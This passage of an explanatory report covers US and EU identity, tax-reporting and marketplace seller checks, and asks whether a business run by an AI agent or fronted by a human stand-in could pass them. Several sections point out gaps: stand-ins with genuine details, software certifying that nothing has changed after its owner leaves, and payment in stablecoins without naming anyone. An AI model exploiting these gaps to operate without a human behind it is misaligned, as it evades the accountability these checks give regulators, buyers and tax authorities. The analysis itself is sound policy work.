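Regulators were worried about that second problem before Synapse failed. In 2022 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, required Blue Ridge Bank in Virginia to improve its oversight of fintech partners and its controls against money laundering. In January 2024 the FDIC issued an order against Lineage over its fintech business. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve issued an order against Evolve that covered its partnerships and its anti-money-laundering program. The Federal Reserve said its action was independent of the Synapse bankruptcy.

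These orders show that some of the same banks had trouble supervising the firms that brought them customers, which could lead to poor identity checks or missing money. They don't show that regulators traced the missing money to poor identity checks. Lineage agreed to a further FDIC order in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026).

In September 2024, the FDIC proposed a rule to address the bookkeeping problem in certain pooled accounts from which customers can make payments. A bank holding such an account would have had to keep records of each customer's balance, or have direct and continuous access to records kept by someone else, and reconcile them every business day. If the firm between the bank and its customers failed, the bank could have used those records to pay customers. Industry groups objected to the proposal's cost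 and breadth, the FDIC's leadership changed in January 2025, and the agency had not adopted the rule by late 2025.

The rule would have had little effect on a business with no human behind it, even if the FDIC had adopted it, because daily reconciliation protects whoever is named in the ledger, including a stand-in.

### Small firms with foreign owners

The effect of the bank orders on a new customer depended on which fintech it approached. A bank that has to review thousands of accounts has a strong reason to drop the ones that cost the most to check, which often belong to small companies with owners abroad. These accounts bring in little money and come with foreign documents that the bank has few ways to confirm.

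Mercury, an app popular with startups, had let many founders outside the United States open accounts for their Delaware companies. Its partner banks included Evolve and Choice Financial. Choice had agreed to an FDIC order about its controls against money laundering in December 2023. In July 2024 Mercury told customers in Ukraine, Nigeria and several other countries that it would close their accounts. The timing suggests that pressure on its banks contributed to the decision, though Mercury may have had other reasons.

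Those founders had passports, and Mercury had already accepted them. Federal law did not, and still does not, forbid banks from serving them. They lost access because a firm decided that its customers in those countries were no longer worth the risk. The rules a small foreign business faces in practice can therefore change without any change in the law.

### Fewer repeat checks since February 2026

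The two tests of the 2018 rule have not changed, but a bank no longer has to apply them as often. Originally, a bank had to identify and verify a company's owners each time the company opened an account. Guidance in 2018 let banks reuse earlier information if the customer confirmed that it was still accurate. Banks continued to complain that the checks were expensive and that they learned little from them.

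On 13 February 2026 FinCEN dropped the requirement. Under FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), a bank has to check a company's owners in three situations:

- when the company opens its first account with the bank
- when the bank learns facts that reasonably cast doubt on what it was told
- when the bank's own procedures for monitoring risk call for a new check

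Suppose Dana opens a bank account for her LLC in March and walks away from the business in June, and the software she left running applies for a savings account in September. The old rule required the bank to get at least a fresh confirmation of who owned and ran the company, which nobody could honestly have given. The 2026 order lets the bank open the second account without asking for one, although banks can still choose to check every time. The bank must still monitor the company's transactions.

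When a bank updates its records, the customer can confirm the existing details by telephone or in writing, and the bank must keep a record of the confirmation. FinCEN acknowledged that the repeated checks could produce useful information, but judged that they no longer fitted a system in which banks concentrate on their riskier customers.

In November 2026 FinCEN proposed making this relief a permanent part of the rule. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, and a final version would take effect 90 days after publication, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026).

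The proposal would also stop banks from accepting an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number, which the IRS issues to people who can't get a Social Security number, as a beneficial owner's identifying number. A foreign owner could still give a passport number. If other signs of risk justified it, the bank could ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work.

A passport might meet the form's requirements and still lead the bank to ask more questions. FinCEN gives a US-resident owner who presents a foreign identity document as an example of possible higher risk, according to Crowell & Moring. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) advises banks to be careful, because Congress, the states or a later administration may examine why they asked.

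The proposal would also let banks obtain the owners' details from a data vendor instead of the customer. The individual who opens the account would still have to certify that the details were accurate.

### With nobody to name

A business with no identifiable human has a harder time getting its first US bank account than it did before 2018. Back then, it needed documents and someone to open the account, but the bank had no general duty to find out who owned or controlled the business. Now the bank must identify at least one individual under the control test. Neither the 2026 order nor the November proposal changes this requirement.

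Since February 2026, it has been slightly easier for a business to keep an account and open others at the same bank. This matters most for a company that started with a human and later lost that person, because each new account used to give the bank a chance to notice that the person was gone.

A business that uses a stand-in faces much the same checks as in 2018. Scrutiny of partner banks has probably made fintechs more selective, but it also excludes honest founders mainly because of where they live. A bank may well expect less trouble from a stand-in with a US address and a Social Security number than from a real owner in Lagos.

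A bank's record of who owns a company matters more now that domestic companies are exempt from the federal ownership register. Banks must still collect this information, as Sanneh reports in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (2026).

An AI that can't open a bank account might try to hold its money in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a joint proposal with the banking regulators, would require the companies that issue these tokens to identify their customers, much as banks do. Someone who receives tokens from another holder isn't necessarily the issuer's customer, so an AI could probably still be paid in stablecoins without giving the issuer a name. But it would need a human to exchange the tokens with the issuer for dollars in a bank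 account.

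## Tax numbers and income reports

A bank will usually ask for the EIN of Dana's LLC before it opens an account. That number, or Dana's own, later appears on the reports that payment firms send the IRS about her sales. These reports began with payments made in 2011, and Congress has since twice changed the amount a platform must pay a seller before it has to report the payments. The EIN rules have only become stricter, and since 2019 almost every applicant has had to name a human.

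### A company can no longer name a company

Applicants for an EIN could once name another company as the responsible party, so the record could link one company to the next without naming a person. The IRS stopped accepting such applications on 13 May 2019, according to The Tax Adviser's *Procedure for obtaining EINs to change May 13* (2019). Only government bodies may still give an EIN instead of a person's tax number.

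According to the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information*, an undated summary of federal guidance, a nominee can't be the responsible party or sign the application.

The IRS's December 2025 instructions limit each responsible party to one EIN per day, however they apply. The limit dates from 2012. In 2025 the IRS told auditors that it would raise the limit to ten that October, because some businesses need a separate entity in each state where they operate. But the limit was still one in its staff manual *Assigning Employer Identification Numbers (EINs)* (2026), which took effect in October 2026.

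If Dana sells the LLC, the company has 60 days to report the new responsible party to the IRS on Form 8822-B, and the IRS largely depends on the company to do so.

### Applying from Lisbon

If Dana lived in Lisbon and had no US office or tax number, she could not use the online application, which issues an EIN immediately. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025), an independent office inside the IRS, lists this restriction among the obstacles applicants face. She could instead fax the form and generally get a number within four business days, or mail it and wait about four weeks.

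The instructions also let applicants with no US office apply by telephone, but the staff manual limits this option to businesses created or organized outside the United States. Dana's LLC is a Delaware company wherever she lives, so staff should tell her to apply by fax or mail.

A caller who qualifies gives her name, tax number, address and date of birth, and IRS staff compare these with their records. They can't do this for a caller who has no US tax number, but under the IRS's *IRM Procedural Update* (2025), they still give her the EIN if her position in the business entitles her to it.

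When a responsible party writes "foreign" or "N/A" on the form instead of a tax number, the IRS has no number to check the name against. A founder in Lisbon therefore waits longer than one in Delaware, even though the IRS can verify less about her.

### What the IRS checks

The IRS issued more than 8.2 million EINs in fiscal year 2024, about 7.2 million of them online. The online system checks that the responsible party's name matches her tax number. It also looks for an existing business with the same name in the same state and, for some entity types, a recorded date of death.

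Passing these checks doesn't show that applicants are who they say they are. *Further Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen the Controls* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined the system. The IRS had rated it at the lowest of three federal levels of identity assurance, which doesn't require linking an applicant to a specific real person. The IRS justified this rating by saying that it knew of no fraud and had other controls, such as the daily limit.

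TIGTA disagreed on both points. Its investigators had uncovered a scheme in which people obtained EINs solely to claim pandemic tax credits, and said they had helped prevent payments of up to $3.5 billion. The daily limit had also failed in some cases. Over three years, 8,206 EINs went to the same responsible party on the same day. The IRS expects to fix this in January 2027. It agreed to move the system up a level only if its yearly evaluation supports the change.

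The auditors also found nine Social Security numbers behind 10,271 EINs issued from 2018 to 2023. That averages about 190 a year for each number, which a person could reach without exceeding the limit of one a day. The limit therefore does little to stop someone who spreads applications over time. The IRS blocked the nine numbers in September 2024, after the auditors alerted the agency.

The 2019 rule has worked better. TIGTA found more than 126,000 EINs issued between June 2019 and December 2023 that listed another business as the responsible party, or around 0.4 percent of the EINs issued in that period, based on the agency's yearly totals. The IRS reviewed a sample and found that its employees had created or updated those records after receiving a form or tax return, because they had conflicting instructions.

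The IRS treats some errors on a paper EIN application as more serious than others. According to its *IRM Procedural Update* (2026), staff reject the form if the responsible party's name and number don't match, or if a private applicant names a company as the responsible party. If the form gives no start date and the business expects no employees, staff enter the current date. They may also assign an EIN when the form is unsigned, but they won't disclose the number to the representative named on the form.

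The IRS doesn't require proof that the business exists. Staff may not refuse an EIN solely because the applicant hasn't yet registered with a state. They do ask for a state certificate when an LLC or corporation of the same name in that state already has an EIN with a different address or responsible party.

The IRS accepts without checking that the named person controls the business and knows about the application, so it is not obvious why the automatic checks would stop an application that named a stand-in with genuine details. There is already a claim that an AI agent has obtained an EIN.

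### From tax form to withheld payments

The EIN application records who is supposed to control a business. Income reports show the IRS how much money the business receives, and the firms that file them have no reason to hide it.

Congress created Form 1099-K in 2008. It covers card payments, such as those Stripe handles for Dana's website, and payments through what the law calls third-party settlement organizations, typically online marketplaces or payment apps that owe money to their sellers.

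The reporting firm first collects the seller's name and tax number, usually on Form W-9. Dana's LLC is disregarded for federal income tax, so she should put her own name and number on the form, and the income is then reported under them. An LLC taxed as a corporation gives its own name and EIN. For these two kinds of payments, federal rules don't require a signature on the W-9 unless the IRS has said that an earlier number was wrong, but many platforms ask for one anyway.

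The firm can check the seller's name and tax number against IRS records through an online matching service. After the end of the year, it sends the seller and the IRS a Form 1099-K showing the total payments. If the name and number don't match, the IRS notifies the firm, which must ask the seller for a correction.

A seller who gives no tax number, or doesn't correct a wrong one, faces backup withholding, which means the firm sends 24 percent of her payments to the IRS. The percentage applies to gross payments, so on $18,000 of card sales it comes to $4,320, even if Dana's profit was only $3,000. She gets credit for the money by filing a tax return.

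An unidentified business could in theory keep trading under backup withholding, but a large share of its payments would be withheld for tax, and nobody could claim the refund. A payment processor's identity checks would probably stop the business first.

### A threshold that fell and came back

Card payments have never had a reporting minimum. According to the IRS's *General information FAQs* (2025), a seller who takes one cent by card should get a form. But marketplaces and payment apps originally had to report a seller only if she both received more than $20,000 and had more than 200 transactions during the year.

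In March 2021 the American Rescue Plan Act lowered the threshold to $600, with no minimum number of transactions, starting with payments made in 2022. Platforms and tax preparers warned that millions of people would receive forms for selling used furniture, even though they owed no tax on the sales. The IRS postponed the change for 2022 and again for 2023, then announced a gradual reduction to $5,000 for 2024, $2,500 for 2025 and $600 for 2026.

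The reduction stopped after its first step, when the One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act restored the old threshold of $20,000 and 200 transactions in July 2025. The IRS (2025) confirmed the change that October. *IRS Issues New FAQs on $20,000 Form 1099-K Threshold Under OBBBA* (Bramwell, 2025) reports that it applies retroactively from the 2022 tax year, so the $600 threshold never legally took effect.

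The same act loosened the rules on backup withholding. A marketplace now has to withhold from a seller who hasn't provided a tax number only after the seller passes both limits, unless the seller also passed them the year before. This change does not apply to card payments.

Some states set lower thresholds, and a platform may voluntarily report smaller amounts. A marketplace that has withheld tax from a seller must file a form for her, whatever the total. A seller who gets no form still owes tax on her profit.

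### Europe asks for more

Under a 2021 European Union directive known as DAC7, platforms have collected sellers' details since January 2023, and they sent their first reports in early 2024. The rules cover people and companies that sell goods, provide personal services, or rent out property or vehicles.

| | Individual seller | Company seller |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, address and date of birth | Legal name, address and business registration number |
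| Tax details | Tax number, or place of birth if there is none; any VAT number | Tax number; any VAT number; any permanent base in the EU |
| Money | Payments and number of sales in each quarter, fees the platform kept, and the receiving bank account if the platform has it | The same |

The platform must check these details against its own records and any free official service for validating tax numbers. If a seller ignores the original request and two reminders, and at least 60 days have passed, the platform must close the account or hold back the seller's money. This is harsher than backup withholding because the seller can lose access to all her earnings.

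DAC7 exempts public bodies, companies listed on a stock exchange, and very large hotel operators. It also exempts anyone who makes fewer than 30 sales of goods in a year and receives no more than 2,000 euros for them. In the United States, a seller only has to be under one of its two limits to avoid a report. A marketplace therefore has to report a single $50,000 antique sale in Europe but not necessarily in the United States.

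Britain has had similar rules since January 2024, based on a model from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The required data and the exemption for small sellers are much the same. Platforms sent their first reports to HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax office, by the end of January 2025.

A DAC7 report on a company doesn't have to name anyone who owns or runs it. Such reports work well for linking money to a registered company, but identifying the people behind it is left to the company register and the bank.

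### Eighteen thousand dollars, three ways

Suppose Dana sells 300 maps in 2026 for a total of $18,000, and Marta, who lives in Lisbon, does the same. Where they sell determines whether a tax office learns of these sales.

| Route | Who reports | What the tax office receives |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, through a US marketplace | Nobody has to under federal law, because she is over 200 sales but under $20,000 | Nothing, unless the marketplace reports voluntarily, has withheld tax or must report under state law |
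| Dana, through her own card account | The processor | A Form 1099-K showing $18,000 |
| Marta, through an EU platform | The platform | Quarterly payments, number of sales and fees, sent to the platform's tax authority and then to Portugal |
| Dana, through the same EU platform | Nobody under DAC7, because she sells goods and lives outside the EU | Nothing under DAC7 |

If Dana's marketplace sales rose to $21,000, the marketplace would have to report her. Moving the original $18,000 of sales to her website would also lead to a report, even though her income hadn't changed. Under IRS guidance, the firm that gives the instruction to pay the seller files the form for card sales. In Dana's case, that is normally Stripe.

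The 1099-K shows gross payments, before refunds, shipping and fees. If Dana refunded $1,500, paid $900 in fees and spent $9,000 on printing and postage, her profit would be $6,600, but the form would still show $18,000. She has to subtract the refunds and expenses on her tax return.

### Sales tax and VAT

Sales tax requires a separate registration. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the US Supreme Court let states require sellers with no local premises to collect sales tax. Most states now do so once a seller passes a threshold, commonly $100,000 of sales into the state in a year. States with a general sales tax make large marketplaces collect it on their sellers' behalf, so Dana mainly has to track sales on her own website. To register with a state, a seller typically has to name an owner or officer and often provide that person's Social Security number.

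In the EU, a small business that sells across borders can usually charge its home country's value-added tax (VAT) until those sales pass 10,000 euros a year. It can then register once and file a single return for the whole EU. A seller outside the EU can't use this threshold. To use the simplified scheme for parcels worth up to 150 euros, the seller generally has to appoint an intermediary in the EU, which becomes liable for the VAT. The intermediary can be a company, so the rule doesn't directly require a human, but that company will want to know who its client is.

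Since January 2024, payment firms in the EU have had to tell VAT authorities about anyone who receives more than 25 cross-border payments from EU customers in a quarter. Dana could appear in those records even though she isn't reported under DAC7.

### If nobody files anything

Having an EIN but filing no business return is not suspicious in itself. TIGTA undertook *Actions Are Needed to Reduce the Risk of Fraudulent Use* (2018) because many EINs never appear on a business tax return. Some belong to companies that never started trading. Dana's LLC has no separate income tax return to file, so the IRS has to notice that her personal return is missing.

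Form 1099-K should make that easier. The IRS estimates that taxpayers misreport or leave off their returns about 55 percent of income on which it gets little or no outside information, compared with about 6 percent of income on which it gets a lot. These kinds of income differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reports, though reports very likely explain part of it.

If Dana took $18,000 through her card account in 2026 and filed nothing, the IRS would have the processor's report by the spring of 2027. It could compare the report with its list of filed returns and write to her within a year or two, but it often doesn't. In February 2024 the IRS announced letters about more than 125,000 missing returns, some going back to tax year 2017, from people whose income reports suggested they had earned over $400,000. It admitted that its program for pursuing non-filers had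 run only sporadically since 2016 because it lacked money and staff.

TIGTA reported similar findings in 2020. One audit counted about 879,000 high-income people who had not filed returns for tax years 2014 to 2016, and found that the IRS had not worked on roughly 369,000 of those cases. Another concluded that the IRS had not pursued billions of dollars in potential tax from taxpayers with Form 1099-K income who had filed no return or reported too little income.

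A small business with reported income could therefore go several years without hearing from the IRS. This is an inference from how the agency treated much larger cases, since nobody seems to have measured the delay for businesses of Dana's size. A business that sells only through US marketplaces and stays under the threshold could go even longer, because no federal report would prompt the IRS to look. There is less public evidence about what European tax offices do with DAC7 reports, though Marta's tax office would have one within weeks of the end of the year.

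The usual three-year limit on assessing more tax starts only when someone files a return, so the IRS can pursue a missing return indefinitely. Penalties and interest accumulate in the meantime. A US LLC owned by one foreign person must also file an information return for any year in which it has certain dealings with its owner, even if it owes no tax. The penalty for missing it starts at $25,000.

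Of all the checks a stand-in might pass for a business, the tax number check seems the most likely to cause her trouble later. If the business has used her name and Social Security number, income reports to the IRS list its sales as hers. She may first learn how much it earned from a letter proposing tax on the full amount, and then have to prove that the money went to someone else.

If no human is left to answer its letters, the IRS can still collect. It can prepare a substitute return from the income reports it has, assess the tax after the deadline for a challenge passes, and then levy the bank account. A substitute return leaves out most business expenses, so an abandoned map shop could owe tax on far more than its profit, and its software could keep taking orders until the levy emptied the account.

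## Seller checks on online marketplaces

Dana sold 300 maps through a US marketplace in 2026. The sales brought in too little for the marketplace to have to report her to the IRS, but enough that it had to identify her. Since June 2023, the federal INFORM Consumers Act has required marketplaces to collect and check the details of their busier sellers. The European Union's Digital Services Act has required something similar for every trader since February 2024. Congress wanted to make it harder for anonymous sellers to sell stolen, counterfeit or unsafe goods, and the European rules have a similar purpose. Neither law clearly requires a company to show which human runs it.

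### Two hundred sales

The US law applies to any "high-volume third party seller". According to the text on the government's GovInfo site, this is an independent seller that has made at least 200 sales of new or unused consumer products on one marketplace, totaling at least $5,000, in any 12-month period within the past 24 months. Consumer products are physical goods for personal or household use, so Dana's maps count but her hiking app doesn't.

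A marketplace has to count only sales made through it, and only those whose payments it processed. A business with 190 sales on each of five marketplaces makes 950 sales without qualifying on any of them. A dealer who sells 150 watches for a total of $60,000 doesn't qualify either. The Act doesn't require identity checks on these sellers, but the marketplace or its payment firm will normally do its own.

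At 60 dollars a map, Dana passed $5,000 with her 84th sale and became a high-volume seller with her 200th. Suppose that was on 1 May. The marketplace must have her provide the following by 11 May:

- a bank account number, or the name of the payee if the business has no account
- the business's tax number, or a personal one if it has none
- a working email address and phone number
- her name if she sells as an individual, or a document if the seller is a company

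The marketplace then has ten days to verify any details it has received. If it has received none, it must send a notice, wait up to ten days and then suspend the seller's future sales until the details arrive. An unidentified seller can trade until about 21 May if the marketplace sends its notice on 11 May.

The marketplace must also remind these sellers at least once a year to keep their details current. The sellers then have ten days to certify electronically that nothing has changed or that they have reported the changes. A seller who ignores the reminder faces the same notice and suspension.

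### A passport or a tax letter

A company can provide either a copy of a government-issued ID for an individual who acts on its behalf, or a government record or tax document that shows its business name and physical address. The FTC, which enforces the Act, describes the same choice in its guidance for marketplaces. A company seller therefore doesn't have to show anyone's ID. The Act doesn't expressly require an ID from an individual seller either, only a name, although the marketplace may want a document to verify the name.

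The tax document is also less work for the marketplace, because the Act presumes that the information in a valid one was correct on the day the government issued it. Dana's LLC could probably use the IRS letter that assigned its EIN. But the IRS doesn't check who controls the business, so the letter isn't reliable evidence of that.

The seller's bank account is better evidence of a human, because the bank had to identify at least one person before opening it. But the marketplace gets only the account number, not the bank's record of who controls the company.

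The Act's definition of "verify" could support a stricter reading. It requires methods that let the marketplace "reliably determine" that documents are valid, belong to the seller or someone acting for it, and are neither stolen nor forged. Comparing a live face with a passport would surely meet that standard, but looking up a company's name in a database would less clearly do so. According to the FTC's guidance, the law doesn't require any particular steps.

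### When buyers learn who the seller is

Once Dana's sales on the marketplace reach $20,000 a year, but not before, the marketplace must show buyers the seller's name, physical address and a way to get in touch. It can put these details on the product page, or in the order confirmation and the buyer's purchase history. The name can be the company's or the one it trades under, so Dana might not have to give her own.

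The marketplace must also tell buyers if a different seller supplied the product, and identify that seller on request. This affects shops that take orders and have someone else ship the goods, which are probably the easiest kind for an AI agent to run.

A seller who works from home can ask the marketplace to show only her state and country. In return, she must answer buyers' questions within a reasonable time. If she doesn't, the marketplace must warn her and then suspend her unless she agrees to let it publish her full details. The Act doesn't require a human to write the answers, so an AI could write them.

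### Every trader in Europe

Marta, the map seller in Lisbon, has to identify herself before she lists her first map. Article 30 of the Digital Services Act (text on the Council of the EU's website) has no minimum number of sales. It covers anyone who sells to EU consumers as a business through a platform, including sellers outside the EU, and it also applies to app stores.

The platform must obtain the trader's:

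- name, address, telephone number and email address
- identification document, or an electronic identification
- payment account details
- entry in a trade register, if it has one
- promise to offer only products and services that comply with EU law

For Marta, the identification document is plainly her identity card or passport. If the trader is a company, it's unclear whose document the platform needs, because the text requires "the identification document of the trader" and a company has no passport. The whole list applies only "where applicable to the trader", so a platform could argue that a register certificate is enough. The CCPC, the consumer regulator that supervises this part of the law in Ireland, repeats the phrase in its publication *The Digital Services Act* without clarifying it. A cautious platform will ask for a director's ID, but the wording doesn't clearly require one.

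Before a trader can sell, the platform must make "best efforts" to assess whether the trader's details are reliable and complete. It can check them against free official databases, such as national trade registers and the EU's system for checking VAT numbers, or ask the trader for supporting documents from reliable sources. Under the law's preamble, platforms don't have to carry out excessive or costly research or disproportionate on-site inspections, and a platform that has made its best efforts does not guarantee the details to consumers. The trader is liable for their accuracy.

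These checks work better for European sellers than for foreign ones. A platform can confirm Marta's VAT number in seconds, but the EU's databases contain little or nothing about Dana's Delaware company, so the platform would have to rely on documents she supplied.

If the platform later has reason to believe a detail is wrong, incomplete or out of date, it must ask the trader to correct it. If the trader doesn't, the platform must "swiftly suspend" the trader's sales to EU consumers until it receives the correction. Traders already selling when the law took effect had until February 2025 to provide their details or face suspension.

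Buyers can see a trader's name, address, phone number, email address and register entry from the first sale. Article 30 has no exception for people who work from home, so Marta's customers may learn where she lives. Dana can withhold her street address from American customers.

Article 31 requires platforms to give traders a place to enter safety and labeling information, to check that they have done so, and to randomly check products against official lists of illegal ones. Under Article 32, a platform that learns it has carried an illegal product must contact everyone who bought it in the previous six months. It must tell them that the product was illegal, who sold it and how to seek redress, which helps them only if the seller's details are true.

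Small platforms are exempt from all these duties. EU law generally counts a firm as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and either its turnover or its balance sheet is no more than 10 million euros. A marketplace run mostly by software, with few employees and assets, could therefore have a large turnover and still be exempt, unless the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated it a very large platform because of its number of users. The US law has no such exemption, and the FTC says the law covers small niche marketplaces too.

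### A human to supervise complaints

If a platform suspends Marta for a wrong address, Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to it free of charge. Even if software made the original decision, the platform must decide her complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". It must also give her the reasons for its decision on the complaint.

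This puts a human touchpoint on the platform's side, whoever the trader is and whoever wrote the complaint, so a shop run by an AI agent has the same right to it. But the law requires supervision without expressly requiring a person to read each complaint, so one employee could perhaps supervise thousands of software-drafted answers. If so, Marta would get less than callers do under Spain's customer-service law, which lets them ask to speak to a person.

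Marta can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. She pays little or nothing, and the body normally decides within 90 days, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. The INFORM Act gives sellers no comparable right, and a suspended American seller mostly depends on the marketplace's own appeal process.

### Beyond the legal minimum

The FTC tells sellers that the US law is "a floor, not a ceiling", and large marketplaces ask for more. In early 2020, Amazon began testing video calls in which its staff compare an applicant's face with an identity document. It has since asked new sellers either to join such a call or to photograph themselves and their ID. Company sellers must also provide an individual's ID, which neither law requires.

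| | INFORM Consumers Act | Digital Services Act | Amazon's own checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must give details | Sellers with 200 sales and $5,000 in 12 months | Every trader selling to EU consumers | Every new seller |
| When | Within 10 days of qualifying | Before the first listing | Before the first listing |
| A company's identity | An individual's ID, or a government record or tax document | The trader's identification document, "where applicable", and any register entry | An individual's ID and company details |
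| Money | Bank account number or payee's name | Payment account details | Bank account and a payment card |
| Method of checking | Any reliable method; the Act presumes tax documents correct | "Best efforts", using free databases or supporting documents | A live photo or a video call |
| Later checks | Certification every year | When the platform has reason to doubt a detail | When Amazon chooses |
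| Who handles an appeal | Not covered | Qualified staff must supervise the decision | Amazon, under whichever law applies |

Amazon could drop the video call without breaking either law. AliExpress, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, has less freedom. It promised stronger identity checks on sellers "through relevant technological means", according to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025). The promise lasts five years, an independent trustee reports on it, and breaking it would breach the Digital Services Act. The Commission's summary doesn't specify the technology or whether a person has to appear on camera.

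### Fines for other failures

The first case under the INFORM Act came more than two years after the law took effect. On 5 September 2025, Whaleco, the company that operates Temu in the United States, agreed to pay $2 million. The government had alleged that Temu did not show buyers enough information about its high-volume sellers, such as their addresses, according to the Justice Department's *Temu Agrees to $2M Civil Penalty and Injunction* (2025). It also alleged that Temu didn't consistently give buyers a way to report suspicious activity. Temu had no telephone line for reports until 15 January 2024, nearly seven months late, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. A court order now requires Temu to comply with the Act.

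The maximum penalty at the time was $53,088 per violation, according to *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case*, a law firm's note. At that rate, $2 million is the penalty for about 38 violations. The marketplace pays the penalty, and the Act sets no fine for a seller who gives false details. State attorneys general can also sue marketplaces.

The European fines are much larger. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission's *Digital Services Act*. On 28 May 2026 it fined Temu 200 million euros for underestimating how often shoppers would come across illegal products. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned a 2024 risk assessment that no longer reflected its systems, according to Jahangir's *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’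 with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026). Temu had until 28 August to submit a plan to fix the problem. The EU had backed the plan by 26 October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).

On 20 July 2026 the European Commission fined AliExpress 550 million euros, the largest penalty under the Digital Services Act at that point. The fine was for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products, according to the Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The failed checks included the one meant to confirm that a seller had a brand's permission, which the Commission found understaffed and easy for traders to get around (Pala, *EU fines AliExpress $628M for failing to curb illegal products*, 2026). AliExpress had to submit its plan by 20 October. A board of national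 regulators then had a month to give an opinion and the Commission another month to decide, which puts the decision at about 20 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026).

Neither marketplace paid these European fines for accepting sellers without proper identification. The Commission investigated AliExpress's identity checks in proceedings opened in March 2024, but settled the matter through the promises of June 2025. It has also asked the fashion marketplace Shein how it traces its traders, according to the European Parliament's *Aliexpress, Temu, Shein in the Spotlight*. The formal proceedings against Shein concern illegal products, addictive design and its recommendation system, and had not led to a fine by July 2026. Marketplaces therefore have little indication yet of what careless identity checks would cost them.

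### How often sellers' details are false

Nobody seems to have published an audit of whether marketplace sellers' names and addresses are real. In the Commission's case against Temu, testers bought products and examined them. The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys* reports that a "very high percentage" of the selected phone chargers failed basic safety tests, and that some baby toys had parts that could suffocate a child. These results show that sellers often break their promises to follow EU law, but not whether their names and addresses were real.

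The best American figures come from the marketplaces themselves. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Bill Cassidy, who had co-sponsored the INFORM Act, asked 46 marketplace companies how they complied with it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *First INFORM Consumers Act Enforcement*. FOX Chicago's *Nearly 3 million online seller accounts removed under federal law* summarizes data that Durbin later released from dozens of companies. The companies had suspended or removed nearly three million seller accounts since the law took effect, but only about 40,000 of those were high-volume accounts suspended for violating it.

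The 40,000 is the more useful number because marketplaces also remove accounts for counterfeits, spam and breaches of their own terms. Roughly half of the 40,000 sellers later met the requirements and returned, so many were probably just late with their paperwork. The others may have given false details, closed down or decided the account wasn't worth the trouble. The figures also leave out false sellers the marketplaces missed.

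Some evidence suggests that identity checks don't keep out people whom a marketplace has already removed. In July 2026, the board of European regulators reported that some sellers evade controls by changing their listings or returning under new identities. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission raised the same problem in its AliExpress investigation. Neither source reports how common the problem is. Neither law sets up a shared list of banned sellers like Mastercard's MATCH.

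In a proper audit, researchers could buy from a random sample of sellers and write to the address each one gave. They would also have to check whether the person named actually ran the business, which is harder to do by letter.

### What an AI could satisfy

A seller can meet the requirements for these seller checks in an afternoon, and an agent can do most of the work. If Amazon asks to see the seller's face, the seller must be present.

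A stand-in can pass these checks, as she can at Stripe or a bank. If she registers as an individual in Europe, the marketplace must show her name and address beside every product, and angry customers may write to her or turn up at her door. If a company registers and only submits her ID, buyers see the company's details instead.

An AI operating without a human could not honestly pass a live photo check or a video call. It would have a better chance if the marketplace checked only what US law requires and the AI's company already had a tax number and a bank account, because it would then need only an email address, a phone number and a document. A human would have been needed to get the tax number and the account, but the marketplace doesn't have to ask whether that human is still involved. In Europe, whether the AI could pass depends on whether the platform takes "identification document"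 to mean a person's ID.

The US law is therefore weakest when a business no longer has a person running it. Suppose Dana's LLC gave the marketplace its IRS letter instead of her passport, and she stopped running the business a year later. The company's name, address, tax number and bank account would stay the same, so her software could truthfully certify that nothing had changed when the yearly reminder arrived.

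## Developer checks at Apple and Google

Dana's company could satisfy a marketplace with a tax letter, but to sell her hiking app it must enroll with Apple, which requires someone to show that they have the authority to sign for the company. Apple and Google both increased their requirements for developers between 2023 and 2026, and Google has begun to extend its checks to Android apps that it doesn't distribute.

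### Enrolling with Apple

To enroll with Apple, an individual developer must be a legal adult where she lives and have an Apple account with two-factor authentication, which requires a code as well as a password. Apple doesn't accept an alias or a P.O. box. If she pays on the web with someone else's credit card, Apple delays the enrollment and asks for a copy of her photo ID.

A company first needs a D-U-N-S number. Dun & Bradstreet asks for the company's legal name, addresses and a work contact, and a staff member may follow up with questions. According to Apple's *D-U-N-S® Number*, the number is free and takes up to five business days, and Apple may need another two to receive the record. The same page lists LLCs among the legal entities that can enroll, so Dana's one-member LLC qualifies as a legal entity if Dun & Bradstreet has recorded it correctly. If the database shows a sole proprietorship,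 Apple won't enroll the company until she has sent Dun & Bradstreet her registration documents and the entry has been corrected.

The company also needs a working public website and an email address at its own domain. Apple then checks the person enrolling the company, who must be its owner or founder, an executive, a senior project lead, or an employee whom a senior colleague has authorized to bind the company. Apple may ask for notarized copies of business documents. A freelance programmer can't avoid these checks by publishing an app on a client's behalf, because the client itself has to enroll and submit the app.

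A person can have the authority to bind a company without running it. For example, a stand-in named as founder in the company's papers has that authority even if she has never opened the app.

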